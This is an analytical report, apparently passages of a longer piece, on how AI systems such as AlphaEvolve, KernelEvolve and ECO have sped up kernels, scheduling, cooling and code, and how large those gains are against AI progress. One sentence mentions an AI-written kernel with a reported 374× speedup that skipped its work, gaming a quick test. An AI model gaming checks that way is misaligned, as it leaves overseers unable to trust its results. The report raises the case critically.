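Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a FlashAttention kernel from a transformer it runs on GPUs for inference. This time AlphaEvolve edited the XLA compiler's output, which people rarely change by hand because its format is meant for debugging. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel became 32% faster and the code preparing its inputs and outputs became 15% faster. The announcement gives the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%.

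Editing this code can change its output, so the system compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This check is much stricter than most benchmark kernels receive, but it takes expert time, which a fully automatic system would have to eliminate.

Google hasn't published how much the faster attention kernel speeds up the whole model. If the kernel took a fifth of the running time, for example, making it 1.32 times as fast would cut the total by about 5%. Novikov and colleagues say that the tiling rule is in production, but they don't say whether the attention code is.

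AlphaEvolve rewrote the RTL of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, removing some unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same simplification, though the announcement doesn't mention this. The change therefore probably saved no area or power in the finished chip.

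### AlphaEvolve since 2025

By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to optimize the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. Google has published no area or power figure for the circuit, though Dean's description suggests that it involved more than removing a few unnecessary bits.

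AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to discard when a chip's fast memory is full. The search took two days, and similar work had taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster any program ran as a result, so this is evidence of saved labour rather than extra computation.

Some outside customers report much larger gains than Google's 1%. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna's code had probably received far less expert attention than Gemini's. The model's quality also improved, so AlphaEvolve may have changed the model itself and not only how it runs.

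Google has also built a system specifically for writing TPU kernels, introduced in September in *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). On eight production kernels, its versions were on average 2.32 times as fast as the human-written ones, according to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026). This is a far larger kernel speedup than AlphaEvolve's 23%, but the effect on a whole job could still be small. If one of these kernels took up 1% of a job's time, making it 2.32 times as fast would save less than 0.6% of the total.

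### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta needs many kernels because it runs more than 1,500 ad-ranking models across Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. A kernel written for one of these chips may run badly on another, or not at all. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for each platform. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months, and much of the work then has to be redone.

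KernelEvolve automates this work with a search similar to AlphaEvolve's. It keeps a tree of kernel versions and repeatedly chooses which ones to develop further. A version's score is the running time of PyTorch's compiled code divided by its own, or zero if it crashes or gives a wrong answer. The language models that write the kernels, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, also receive measurements from profiling tools that can show why a kernel is slow, for example because it is waiting for memory.

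Public language models were not trained on code for MTIA, because the chip is proprietary. KernelEvolve therefore looks up the relevant parts of Meta's internal manuals and adds them to the prompt. The same approach should work for any new chip with good documentation.

#### Kernels that didn't exist before

KernelEvolve generated kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on three hardware platforms, and all 480 were correct. An expert who took two to eight weeks per kernel would need between 18 and 74 years to write them all. The actual time saved is smaller, because many of these operations are simple and Meta would probably never have paid for hand-optimized versions of them all.

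Having a kernel at all can matter more than its speed. Meta uses more than 200 operations to prepare raw data before an advertising model makes a prediction, such as shortening a list of posts that somebody has viewed. If a chip lacks a kernel for just one of these operations, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers or postpone the model's launch on that chip. For one production model, the separate servers added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to requests that have to finish in under 100 milliseconds. Speedup figures don't measure this benefit because there was no earlier kernel to compare with.

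#### Gains for whole models

The kernels in the team's production examples ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The largest speedup was for a normalization step on MTIA, where PyTorch's code has probably had less tuning than on Nvidia's GPUs.

Meta also reports gains for whole models in its engineering article *KernelEvolve* (2026). On Nvidia GPUs, the inference throughput of an advertising model called Andromeda rose by more than 60% over a strong baseline that already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. On MTIA, the training throughput of another advertising model rose by more than 25%. The same work therefore takes about 38% less time for inference on the first model and 20% less for training on the second.

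These savings are far larger than the 1% for Gemini, partly because recommendation models spend much less of their time on standard matrix multiplications. In the recommendation model that Agarwal and colleagues measured, 58% of inference time went to kernels that a language model had a realistic chance of improving. If Andromeda is similar, those kernels would have to run about 2.8 times as fast on average to produce Meta's result, which is plausible given the speedups of the individual kernels. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a much smaller saving, 8.6%, but they used far fewer attempts and improved only some of their kernels.

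Meta chose which two models to report and hasn't published an average for all its models, so the gain across its whole fleet could be much smaller than 60%. Meta also says KernelEvolve's kernels often match or beat those of human experts, but the published speedups are relative to PyTorch and don't test this directly.

### OpenAI's kernels for Jalapeño

OpenAI reports that AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts on the Jalapeño chip. The comparison covered selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks from GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model. A mixture-of-experts block sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, so the chip has to move data between them efficiently.

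The full model's running time would fall by 17% to 22% if the selected blocks took half of it, and by 27% to 36% if they took 80%. These would be large reductions, but the selected blocks may be the ones where the AI did best.

The experts' code was also written for a new chip. The first Jalapeño chips reached OpenAI's lab only about three months before the company reported the comparison, although engineers could have started earlier with simulations. Experts have had years to optimize kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, and they would probably have improved their Jalapeño code with more time. The speedup is still useful, because a company has to run its models on a new chip before its engineers have had years to optimize code for it.

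Jalapeño's design may have made the task easier. Programmers specify where data goes and when the chip's parts communicate, and the timing is predictable, so an agent can better predict how a code change will affect speed. Some of the AI's success may not carry over to chips with less predictable timing.

OpenAI also used its Codex coding agent with GPT-Astra to get three open-weight models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. These models weren't part of the original plan for the chip. OpenAI doesn't say how long the work would have taken without AI or how many engineers took part, so it's unclear how much labour AI saved. The chip had not yet entered service when OpenAI reported these results in August, so the kernels had less of a production record than Google's or Meta's.

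### Who measured the gains and who could repeat them

Every result in the table comes from the company that built the system.

| Result | Local gain | Gain for the whole job | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | 23% | 1% less training time | Experts' tiling rule |
| AlphaEvolve, attention kernel | 32% | Not published | Compiler's optimized code |
| KernelEvolve, Andromeda | Not published | Over 60% more inference throughput | torch.compile and vendor libraries |
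| KernelEvolve, MTIA training | Not published | Over 25% more training throughput | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño blocks | 1.5–1.8x | Not published | Experts' code |

Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements because Google keeps Gemini's kernels private, Meta keeps its advertising models private, and independent testers don't have access to MTIA or Jalapeño.

People outside Google can test the methods on other problems. In December 2025, Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers, who supply their own programs and scoring functions (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025). Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* includes practice problems, such as packing circles into a square. Anyone can also run open-source versions. One of these, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine algorithm-discovery benchmarks.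 This is good evidence that the search method works outside Google, though it doesn't test the kernel results.

MaxKernel is easier to check because Google has released its code. Besides the result on Google's production kernels, Voss reports an average speedup of 1.58 times on the 50 tasks in JaxBench. Independent engineers could rerun such a benchmark with a stronger baseline, as Zhang and colleagues did with KernelBench.

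Novikov and colleagues don't explain whether they measured the 1% saving from the Gemini kernel on real training runs or calculated it from the kernel's speedup. A calculated figure could be too high if the chips spend some of the saved time waiting for data from other chips. Google could make the claim much easier to assess by publishing the kernel's share of training time before and after the change.

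## Datacenter scheduling and cooling

An early version of AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The rule is a few lines long, and Borg, Google's scheduler, uses it to help choose a machine for each job.

### How capacity gets stranded

A job needs several resources at once, mainly processors and memory, and can run only on a machine with enough of each. Suppose two machines have free capacity and three jobs arrive one after another.

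| | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A (free) | 12 | 24 GB |
| Machine B (free) | 6 | 48 GB |
| Job 1 (needs) | 2 | 16 GB |
| Job 2 (needs) | 8 | 16 GB |
| Job 3 (needs) | 4 | 32 GB |

If the scheduler puts job 1 on machine A, A has 10 processors left but only 8 GB of memory, which is too little for job 2. Machine B has too few processors for job 2, so job 3 goes there and job 2 has to wait, even though the two machines together still have 12 processors and 24 GB free, more than it needs. If a small job then takes the last 8 GB on A, the rest of A's processors are stranded, and no job can use them until one on A finishes.

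If job 1 goes to B instead, all three jobs fit, because job 2 takes most of A and job 3 fills the rest of B. The scheduler has to choose a machine for job 1 without information about later jobs, and a typical group of machines managed by Borg already had about 10,000 machines in 2015.

*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google measures stranding for its cloud customers' virtual machines (slices of a physical computer that each behave like a separate one). A simulation adds a typical mix of virtual machines to the cluster until no more fit, and the remaining capacity counts as stranded.

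### The rule AlphaEvolve found

Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, then scores them. For each machine, let *c* be the share of its free processors that the job would take and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule penalizes a placement that would use up one resource much faster than the other. The *c* + *m* term favours machines with plenty of free capacity.

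In the example, job 1 would take a sixth of A's free processors but two thirds of its free memory, for a score of about −5.1. On B it would take a third of each, for a score of about −2.7. The rule picks B, and all three jobs fit.

AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing rule. A simulator scored each new version by replaying past workloads from Google's datacenters. The engineers then tested the best version on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so they rolled it out to the whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results.

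A bad scoring rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine that can't run it, because Borg excludes those machines first. This made the task unusually safe for an automated search. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have chosen the machine. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy, but they don't give figures for the comparison.

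#### What the 0.7% covers

The announcement by Novikov and colleagues describes the gain as 0.7% of Google's "worldwide compute resources", and Google Cloud calls them "our global compute resources". Both phrases could include TPUs and GPUs. But the rule is based only on processors and memory, so it can't directly recover idle TPUs or GPUs. Google hasn't said whether these count towards the total, or how it combined processors and memory into one percentage. The cautious reading is that Google gained 0.7% more capacity on general-purpose servers.

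It is also unclear how Google separated the rule's effect from that of other changes. Ling and colleagues explain that this is hard in production because the workload and the number of machines keep changing. For several of their tests, they split a group of machines in half and changed the scheduler on only one half. Novikov and colleagues don't describe such a comparison, although the agreement with the simulator is reassuring.

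The baseline was the rule then in production, which Google has not published. It was probably good, because engineers had been improving Borg's scoring for years. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), the original method spread jobs across all the machines. This left room for sudden increases in load but broke the free capacity into small pieces. The opposite approach, best fit, packs machines as tightly as possible, which keeps some free for large jobs but causes trouble when a job needs more resources than its owner expected.

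By 2015 Google had replaced these with a hybrid rule that was designed to reduce stranding and packed jobs 3% to 5% more efficiently than best fit. The 0.7% may not measure packing efficiency, but the human-designed rule seems to have brought a much larger improvement than AlphaEvolve, which had less waste left to remove.

Even so, 0.7% is a lot of hardware for a company of Google's size. In a hypothetical fleet of a million servers, it is equivalent to adding 7,000 servers without having to buy, house or power them. The gain lasts as long as the rule works. Similarly, Meta (2026) warns that a slowdown of just 0.1% can significantly increase its power consumption.

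### Job limits, predictions and learned schedulers

Companies were using machine learning to manage datacenters well before language models could write scheduling rules. One aim was to reduce the capacity that jobs reserve but never use. Google engineers can set a memory limit for each job they submit to Borg, the company's cluster manager. Borg may kill a job that exceeds its limit, so engineers tend to request more memory than they need.

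Google's Autopilot sets each job's resource limits automatically, based on its past use. In a 2020 paper, Google reported that jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their limits unused, compared with 46% for jobs with manual limits. A job that uses 54 GB of memory would reserve 100 GB at the manual rate and about 70 GB at Autopilot's. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs with severe out-of-memory problems by a factor of ten. By then, the jobs it managed accounted for more than 48% of the fleet's resource use.

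These figures don't mean that Autopilot freed 30% of Google's memory. Borg already let low-priority jobs run on capacity that other jobs had reserved but weren't using, so some of the apparently wasted capacity was already in use. The two groups of jobs may also have differed in other ways.

Microsoft's Resource Central, from 2017, predicts how long virtual machines in the Azure cloud will run and how busy their processors will be. A scheduler can use these predictions to put more virtual machines on a server than it could handle if they were all busy at once. Microsoft put the service into production, but its first published evidence that the predictions help fit virtual machines onto servers more efficiently came from simulations of real workloads.

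Decima, a 2019 system from MIT, let a neural network make the scheduling decisions itself. It used reinforcement learning to learn how to order the stages of data-processing jobs, where some stages can't start until others finish. On a cluster of 25 machines, it reduced the average time to complete a job by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules. Decima influenced later research, but no company appears to have reported using it in production. Judging by Google's reasons for preferring AlphaEvolve's rule to reinforcement learning, one explanation may be that operators are reluctant to hand a critical system to a network whose decisions they can't easily inspect.

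### DeepMind's cooling control

In 2016 DeepMind announced that a machine learning system had reduced the energy used for cooling at a Google datacenter by 40%, compared with running the same equipment without its recommendations. The system used neural networks to predict how different settings for the cooling equipment would affect energy use.

The 40% was a cut in cooling energy, though people have often repeated it as a cut in the datacenter's whole electricity bill. Most of the electricity goes to the computers. The same announcement gave a 15% reduction in overhead, which is the energy a datacenter uses for anything other than computing. Google's overhead at the time averaged about 12% of the energy its computers used. If this datacenter was typical, the saving was 0.15 × 12%, or 1.8% of the computers' energy, which is about 1.6% of the site's total.

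At first, human operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. In 2018 Google let a newer version control the cooling directly at several datacenters, within safety limits and under the operators' supervision. Google reported that this system cut cooling energy by about 30% on average, up from 12% when it started. DeepMind later worked with the cooling company Trane to test a related method in two commercial buildings, and reported savings of 9% and 13%. Google doesn't seem to have published a recent figure for its whole fleet.

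Using less electricity for cooling saves money at any datacenter, but it allows more computation only where electricity limits the number of chips. At such a site, Google could use the 1.6% it saves to run more chips.

### Scheduling by predicted lifetime

Microsoft and Google have used predictions of how long virtual machines will run to decide where to put them, so that more physical machines become completely empty. One long-running virtual machine can keep a physical machine occupied for months after everything else on it has finished. A cloud company needs empty machines to host its largest virtual machines, which can fill a whole physical machine. Empty machines also speed up software updates and can be switched to a low-power mode.

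At Google, 88% of virtual machines run for less than an hour, but the other 12% use 98% of the resources. A scheduler can therefore do well even if it places most virtual machines poorly, as long as it places the long-running ones well.

Microsoft's approach, as Ling and colleagues describe it, predicts a virtual machine's lifetime once, when it starts. Small errors then accumulate. If the model mistakes a long-running virtual machine for a short one 1% of the time, and the scheduler puts 70 supposedly short ones on the same physical machine over time, the chance that at least one is long-running is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. Microsoft deployed a more cautious version that tolerates such errors but gains less when the predictions are right. This version increased packing density by 2% in production.

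Google's scheduler, Borg, updates its prediction of a virtual machine's remaining lifetime as the machine runs. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a new virtual machine is expected to run for 0.2 days. If it is still running after a day, it probably isn't one of the short-lived ones, and the expected remaining time rises to four days. After a week, the expected remaining time is ten days. The model uses decision trees and takes about nine microseconds per prediction, so Borg can run it often.

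Ling and colleagues developed three ways to use the predictions. NILAS puts virtual machines on the same physical machine if they are likely to finish at around the same time. LAVA fills the gaps beside long-running virtual machines with ones that should finish at least ten times sooner, so that a wrong prediction is less likely to keep the physical machine occupied for longer. When Borg has to empty a physical machine, LARS first moves the virtual machines with the longest remaining lifetimes, so that some of the others finish before they need to be moved. In simulations that assumed perfect predictions, LARS avoided about 4.5% of the moves.

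In simulations of 24 groups of machines, LAVA raised the share of empty machines by 6.5 percentage points over Borg's existing method, compared with 6.1 for NILAS and 5.0 for a version of Microsoft's method. The baseline was strong because Google had already replaced best fit for its virtual machines with a method that leaves free space in useful shapes.

The published production results are for NILAS. By the time the paper came out, Google had been using it for about a year across one family of virtual machines, where it increased the share of empty machines by 4 percentage points. In pilot tests on individual groups of machines, the increase ranged from 2.3 to 9.2 points. If Google can power down or reassign those machines, each point is worth up to 1% of the group's capacity.

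Ling and colleagues also report that stranded processor capacity fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%. These figures come from a single pilot group and are quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 5.5% for processors. Ling and colleagues don't say whether the 3% is in percentage points. If it is, Google gained the use of 3% of the group's processor capacity. If it is instead a share of what had been stranded, and a tenth of the processors were stranded before, the gain was only 0.3%.

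Neither figure can be added to AlphaEvolve's 0.7%, because both systems are designed to recover some of the same unused capacity and the lifetime results cover only certain groups of virtual machines.

### ECO and inefficient software

A datacenter can also do more work if its programs are more efficient. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses language models to find and fix inefficient code across the company's software. Google has billions of lines of code, so asking a model to review all of it would be expensive and would give engineers too many poor suggestions.

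ECO builds a dictionary of common mistakes from more than 55,000 edits that Google's programmers had made to speed up their code. A fleet-wide profiler identifies the functions that use the most processor time, and a search tool searches them for code that resembles a known mistake. A language model then writes a fix. ECO runs the relevant tests and has the model review its own work, and a human owner of the code decides whether to accept the change. Google then monitors the program and can reverse the change if it causes problems.

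Many of the fixes are tiny. For example, a function might copy a large record just to read one part of it, and changing a few characters would let it read the original instead. Another common fix is to reserve enough memory for a whole list at the start, so that the program doesn't have to move the list whenever it outgrows its space.

Google has accepted more than 6,400 of ECO's changes, covering over 25,000 lines of code, and had to reverse only 0.5% of them. That is a good safety record, but it excludes suggestions that tests or reviewers rejected, so it doesn't measure what share of ECO's suggestions were good. Lin and colleagues report that code owners approved about 40% of the fixes for unnecessary copying, and 41% of those for lists, without making comments that needed a response. They approved only 5% of the fixes for repeated table lookups this way, as these require more restructuring.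 Owners accepted some other changes after discussion.

Human reviewers also made mistakes. In one case, ECO wrote a correct fix, but the reviewer asked for a different one. The reviewer's version greatly increased processor use, and Google had to reverse it.

#### How many cores ECO saved

In their 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues put the savings at "several hundred thousand normalized CPU cores". The first version, *ECO* (2025), gave a larger figure for the same number of changes, an average of more than 500,000 cores per quarter. If each quarter's savings were new, the total after a year would have been over two million. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the difference, but it was peer-reviewed, so its lower figure is safer to use.

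A normalized core is a fixed amount of processing power, based on one core of a particular machine, so a saving of 300,000 normalized cores could mean more or fewer than 300,000 physical cores. At a hypothetical 100 normalized cores per server, it would equal 3,000 servers. Google doesn't publish the size of its fleet, so the saving can't be converted to a percentage of the total.

ECO can be useful without being better than human programmers because it can look for problems in far more code than experts have time to read. In a small test on unnecessary copying, an expert made the program 3.59 times as fast, while a typical attempt by the model made almost no difference. The model's best attempt made the program 5.9 times as fast, but another slowed it to a twentieth of its original speed. Lin and colleagues estimate that using the language model for 10,000 changes would cost about $3,000,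 even at the prices of Google's most expensive model at the time.

The easy savings may not last. Lin and colleagues say that ECO has already fixed many of the simple problems, and that the remaining ones are more complex and produce more false alarms. Better models could partly make up for this, since some changes involving many files were too difficult for early versions of ECO but became possible later.

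Meta has similar agents that can find an inefficiency and prepare a code change for an engineer to review. Meta says automatic diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to half an hour. This saves engineers' time, but how much computing capacity it frees depends on what they then fix.

Novikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had also improved Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner periodically reorganizes its stored data, so it writes more data than its users send it. AlphaEvolve's new rules for this process reduced the ratio of data written to data received by 20%. Google hasn't published the effect on the database's total running cost.

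### Why AI training clusters are different

Most of these gains are on general-purpose servers, so they are weak evidence about clusters that train large AI models. A training job usually takes over whole machines for days or weeks, which leaves few opportunities to combine jobs with different needs on one machine. Processors and memory also rarely run out first, because the accelerators are the scarce and expensive part.

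Training clusters waste capacity in other ways. The accelerators exchange results throughout a training run, so the job generally can't start until all of them are available. If it needs 1,024 and only 1,000 are free, those 1,000 may sit idle until 24 more become available. The scheduler could lend them to smaller jobs, but it would have to get them back quickly. It also needs to choose accelerators with fast connections to each other. Once the job is running, a single broken or slow accelerator can hold up the rest. Neither AlphaEvolve's Borg rule nor ECO's fixes to ordinary C++ programs address these problems.

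AI companies also use general-purpose servers, for example to prepare training data and to run the code that agents write. If such servers made up a tenth of a company's computing costs, recovering 0.7% of their capacity would save about 0.07% of the total. Cooling control applies more directly, since accelerators produce a lot of heat. But where overhead is already low, even a large cut in cooling energy frees only a little power for more chips.

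## How the measured gains compare and what they add up to

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is one of the few improvements to the compute stack with a published gain for a company's whole operation. For most others, companies have published only local gains. In the table, "est." marks a rough calculation from published figures.

| Layer | Case | Local gain | System gain | Baseline | Measured by | In use | Dispute |
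|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | AlphaChip | 3.2–6.2% less wire | Not published | Google's engineers | Google | Yes | High |
| Layout | DSO.ai, Cerebrus | 3–6% less power, 5% less area | 5% smaller die on one project | Usually not stated | Vendors, customers | Yes | Low |
| Circuits | PrefixRL | 25% smaller adder | 0.05% smaller chip (est.) | Standard design tools | Nvidia | Yes | Low |
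| Circuits | OpenAI's models, Jalapeño | 10–13% less area | Not published | The team's initial blocks | OpenAI | Planned for end of 2026 | Some, over the schedule |
| Circuits | OpenAI's models, AMD GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | Not published | AMD's optimized blocks | OpenAI, AMD | Not yet | Low |
| Compiler | Google's autotuners | Programs 5% faster on average | About 2% of TPU time | XLA's defaults | Google | Yes | Low |
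| Kernels | GPT-5.6 on KernelBench | 1.235x median on 22 of 56 tasks | 0.7–1.3% of running time (est.) | Best PyTorch option | Agarwal and colleagues | No | Some, over baselines |
| Kernels | AlphaEvolve, Gemini | 23% | 1% less training time | Experts' rule | Google | Yes | Low |
| Kernels | KernelEvolve | 1.25–17x | 25% more training throughput on one model, 60% more inference on another | PyTorch | Meta | Yes | Low |
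| Kernels | OpenAI's models, Jalapeño | 1.5–1.8x | Not published | Experts' code | OpenAI | Planned for end of 2026 | Low |
| Scheduling | AlphaEvolve, Borg | n/a | 0.7% of capacity | Google's previous rule | Google | Yes | Low |
| Cooling | DeepMind's control system | 40% less cooling energy | 1.6% of a site's electricity (est.) | Same equipment without it | Google | Yes | Low |

A "Low" in the last column is weaker evidence for a result than it appears. People argue about AlphaChip partly because Google released code that they could run. Nobody outside Meta can run KernelEvolve on Meta's advertising models, so outsiders have little basis for disputing its results.

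### What the better-supported results have in common

The better-supported results mostly come from problems with a quick automatic test. A kernel takes milliseconds to time, and Google could score a scheduling rule by replaying old workloads. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as particularly helpful where "progress can be clearly and systematically measured". A chip project's schedule is much harder to test, because each project happens once and takes many months. AlphaChip had a quick test too, but its proxy cost was only loosely related to the quality of the finished layout. The 374× kernel that skipped its work showed that a quick test is also only useful if it is hard to cheat.

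The strength of the baseline matters at least as much. Engineers had been improving XLA and Borg for years before adding machine learning, which then produced gains of a few percent or less. Very large speedups, such as KernelEvolve's 17×, were measured against code that had probably received much less attention. A very large speedup is therefore a reason to check the starting code first.

Nobody outside Google can check its production figures, which measure gains on the company's real workloads. Anyone can rerun AutoTVM, Ansor or KernelBench, but they don't come with such a measurement. No result in the table combines a reliable test that is easy to run, a strong baseline, outside replication and a measured system gain. Google's figures for scheduling and Gemini training are probably the best available, because both had respectable baselines and Google put both changes into use.

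### Adding up two of Google's gains

The scheduling rule gives Google 0.7% more capacity, and the faster kernel cuts Gemini's training time by 1%. Where both apply, the gains multiply, so it is convenient to add their logarithms:

ln(1.007) + ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.007 + 0.010 = 0.017

A company with both gains would get about 1.7% more computation from the same machines. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and 1.7% of that is almost $700 million a year.

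The two gains together are small compared with the pace of AI progress. By a common estimate, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so on a logarithmic scale the two gains equal about 1.5% of a year's algorithmic progress, or five to six days.

#### Newer estimates of software progress

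The threefold rate may be too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives it some independent support, estimating about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compared models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates, has a central estimate of 6×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, taken from a 2024 study.

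In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for the rate of software progress is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho calls it software progress because it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Ho also tries to include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

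Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers often have to fit a trend to a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally as a monthly rate, that fivefold gain compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.

Researchers also measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at only 1.6× a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. The two Google gains look small at any of these rates, equaling 13 days of progress at 1.6× a year and a day and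 a half at 60×.

#### Growth in computing power

Companies are also training on far more hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023.

Combining these two rates would count cheaper chips twice, because cheaper chips are one reason training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× yearly gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2×, which is roughly the whole growth in training compute. Growth in compute can be combined with software progress, though, and at 5× and 10× a year respectively, they multiply to 50× a year.

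### A generous case

The two Google gains leave out almost everything in the comparison table, including all the chip design and kernel results of 2026. Suppose that one company managed to get a result near the top of the published range at every layer:

- 0.7% more capacity from scheduling.
- 9% less training time from compiler tuning, the upper end of what Google's figures imply.
- 25% more training throughput from AI-written kernels, as Meta reported for one advertising model.
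- 13% less chip area, with all the saved space turned into useful work. This treats the whole chip like the standard cells in Jalapeño's vector unit, for which 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's 13% estimate.

The logarithms are 0.007, 0.094, 0.223 and 0.139, which add up to 0.46, so the company would get 59% more computation for the same money. The next table converts both cases into time, at several rates of progress.

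| Kind of progress | Rate per year | Two Google gains | Generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 16 days | 14 months |
| Algorithms, common estimate | 3× | 6 days | 5 months |
| Software, Ho's best guess | 10× | 3 days | 74 days |
| Training compute | 5× | 4 days | 105 days |
| Training compute and software | 50× | 2 days | 43 days |

The fairest comparison is with improvement in chip performance per dollar, since better kernels and scheduling also provide more computation for the same money. In the generous case, the gains add up to more than a year of that improvement, which would be a serious contribution. But most of the recent growth in training compute came from spending more, so the contribution to AI progress as a whole is much smaller.

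The software rows compare sizes only. A faster kernel gets through a training run's operations sooner without reducing their number, so it belongs with the growth in compute.

The generous case overstates the gains in several ways. Some of the time saved by compiler tuning is also counted under better kernels, and ordinary search produces most of the tuning gain. Without the tuning, the 43 days fall to about 34. The kernel gain is for an advertising model, and large language models spend more of their time on matrix multiplications that experts have already optimized. The chip-design figure is for an inference chip, and no company has shown that a whole chip can shrink as much as its most improved block.

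### What the sum leaves out

Even the 1.7% probably overstates how much those two gains helped AI training, because they are percentages of different totals. The scheduling rule seems to help mainly general-purpose servers, and if those made up a tenth of a company's computing costs, the sum would fall to about 1.1%. The 1% saving is in Gemini's training time, so it doesn't apply to the computers that serve users.

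The largest error in the other direction comes from gains that companies haven't published. Efficient kernels are a competitive advantage, so companies have a reason to keep them private, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Google DeepMind's 2026 update on AlphaEvolve adds several examples of gains, including a roughly fourfold speedup in training and running models of molecules for Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, and a nearly 9% cut in the storage some software takes up. But the update has no new figure for Google's whole fleet, so we can't tell whether the 0.7% has grown.

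AI would have to provide about 48% more computation from the same hardware to contribute a tenth of one year's combined progress, which is roughly 23 times the Google sum on the logarithmic scale. That isn't impossible, especially if the gains accumulated over several years, but it would mean that companies had publicized their small successes and kept almost all the others quiet. Companies also have good reasons to publish their best results and omit their failures, so the published gains are probably larger than typical.

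Compute and software are also not fully separate, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer (the design behind modern language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. Extra computation can therefore increase the benefit of an algorithm that a lab already has. If the same relationship held for today's far larger training runs, which nobody has tested, the 1.7% would have the effect of about 2.4%. The combined figure in the table would still be only a little over two days.

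### One-time and repeated gains

Most of these gains are one-time improvements, although dividing a gain by one year's progress makes it sound like a contribution to the growth rate. Google Cloud describes the scheduling rule as "continuously recovering" capacity, which means that the same 0.7% stays available, not that Google gains a further 0.7% every year.

At 50× a year, a one-time gain of 1.7% puts a company about a day and a half ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead is the same five years later. If AI found another 1.7% every year, the lead after five years would be about eight days.

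Kernels are harder to classify because engineers have to rewrite them for new chips. If AI-written kernels were 25% faster than human ones on every generation of hardware, a company using them would always have 25% more throughput than it would with human kernels. But its computing power would not grow any faster unless the AI's advantage over human engineers kept widening. That gets harder as a kernel approaches the hardware's limit, although new chips and models also create new inefficiencies to remove.

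The generous case also compares several years of work with one year of progress. Google spent five years developing and running its latest compiler tuner. A 9% saving spread over those five years is less than 2% a year.

### Saved engineer time

Saved labour can't be added to this total, because an engineer's month has no fixed value in computation. It may still matter more than all the efficiency gains. Hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, but engineers who finish early can work on other things, including algorithms, which seem to improve much faster than chips.

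Nvidia's saving of 80 engineer-months on standard cells recurs with each new manufacturing process. The company has to move a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells each time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Nvidia has also trained language models on its internal documents, so that junior designers can ask the models how a block works without interrupting a senior engineer. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time that saves.

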